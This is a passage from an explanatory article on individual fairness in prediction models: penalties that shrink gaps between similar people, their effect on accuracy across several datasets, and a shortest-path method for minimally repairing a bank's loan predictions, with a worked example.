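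The average gap between neighbours also fell, so differences cancelling out can't explain all of the improvement. At the strongest penalty setting, the gap fell by 25 per cent on Adult, 68 per cent on COMPAS, 91 per cent on salaries and 98 per cent on medical charges. The fall on medical charges is less impressive than it sounds, because the model ended up predicting almost the same charge for both neighbours. Their predicted charges typically differed by a factor of about 2.2 before the penalty and by less than 2 per cent afterwards. On this dataset, every step towards smaller gaps increased the prediction error.

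The effect on accuracy varied widely between datasets. For one type of survival model, Zhao and Ng measured how often the model correctly predicted which of two people would have the event first, where 0.5 is chance. On WHAS, the heart attack data, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.54 under a strong penalty. On ROSSI, which records the rearrest of 432 released prisoners, it rose from 0.56 to 0.64, perhaps because the penalty kept the model from fitting noise.

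They also tried a penalty that concentrates on the largest residuals. On the salary data, 1.3 per cent of people had residuals above 0.05 with this penalty, compared with 7.6 per cent with a penalty on the average residual. The typical prediction error was a third higher.

The penalty does not guarantee a small gap for any particular pair. The only evidence that it helps new applicants is that gaps also shrank among people the model had not trained on. It still takes a lot of computation on large datasets if the graph joins everyone within a fixed distance, because the number of edges then grows with the square of the number of people.

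### The smallest repair, by shortest paths

A result that Shah published in November 2026 gives an exact guarantee for any chosen set of pairs, without a linear program. The bank draws a graph with an edge for each protected pair and labels the edge with the largest gap it allows. Let ρ(u, v) be the length of the shortest path between u and v, adding up the labels along the way, or 1 if that is smaller or no path exists. Two people joined by a path can't differ by more than ρ without breaking a limit somewhere along it. The smallest possible largest change is

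½ × the largest value of |h(u) − h(v)| − ρ(u, v) over all pairs, or 0 if no value is positive,

where h is the original prediction. It can't be smaller, because two people who each move by r come at most 2r closer. For B and C this gives ½ × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075, the same answer as the linear program. No retrained model that respects the same limits can do better for these people.

To find a repair of this size, the program computes two numbers for each person u. The lower one is the smallest value of h(v) + ρ(u, v), and the upper one is the largest value of h(v) − ρ(u, v), where v ranges over everyone, including u. The repaired prediction is halfway between them.

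| Applicant | Bank | Lower | Upper | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The lower and upper columns are each valid repairs on their own. The lower column changes only C's prediction, and the upper column changes only A's and B's. Averaging the two columns halves the largest change. With a cut-off of 0.50, the decision could change only for people whose original prediction was within 0.075 of it. C and D are both that close, and C loses the loan.

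Once the graph exists, the number of steps is proportional to (number of edges + n) × log n. If each person in Income has five neighbours, that is under three million steps. Protecting every pair is also feasible. When the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the direct edge is always a shortest path, so a single pass over the 455 million distances is enough. This takes about 14 seconds at the speed assumed earlier and stores only a few numbers per person. The linear program is still necessary if the bank wants to minimise its own costs, because the shortest-path method treats a change as equally bad no matter whose prediction it affects.

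With a smaller graph, repairing the protected pairs can create violations elsewhere. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an old standard allows neighbours to differ by at most 1/3. A new standard allows a difference of only 1/6 between the first two people and between the last two. Moving the scores in each of these pairs towards each other by 1/12 satisfies the new standard, but widens the middle gap to 1/2, which breaks the old one. Satisfying both requires moving at least one score by 1/6, twice as far. With n people, keeping the old standard can multiply the necessary change by up to n/2, although Shah proves a smaller maximum when every permitted gap is above some minimum.

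The guarantee covers only the people in the graph, but if the repair protects every pair of them, a method McShane published in 1934 can extend it to new applicants. For each existing applicant i with repaired prediction f(i), a new applicant x must get a prediction between f(i) − d(x, i) and f(i) + d(x, i). If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, all these ranges share at least one value. Someone at position 0.25 must get exactly 0.375, the only value in the ranges for both B and C, while someone at 0.45 can get anything from 0.40 to 0.575. Finding the allowed range for a new applicant requires computing n distances, one to each existing applicant.

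New applicants also satisfy the condition with one another if the bank gives each of them the middle of their range, but they may not if it keeps its own prediction whenever that falls within the range. For example, two people at 0.45 and 0.46 could get predictions of 0.40 and 0.58. The bank can prevent this by adding each new applicant to the pool before deciding on the next, but then a person's chance of a loan depends on who applied before them.
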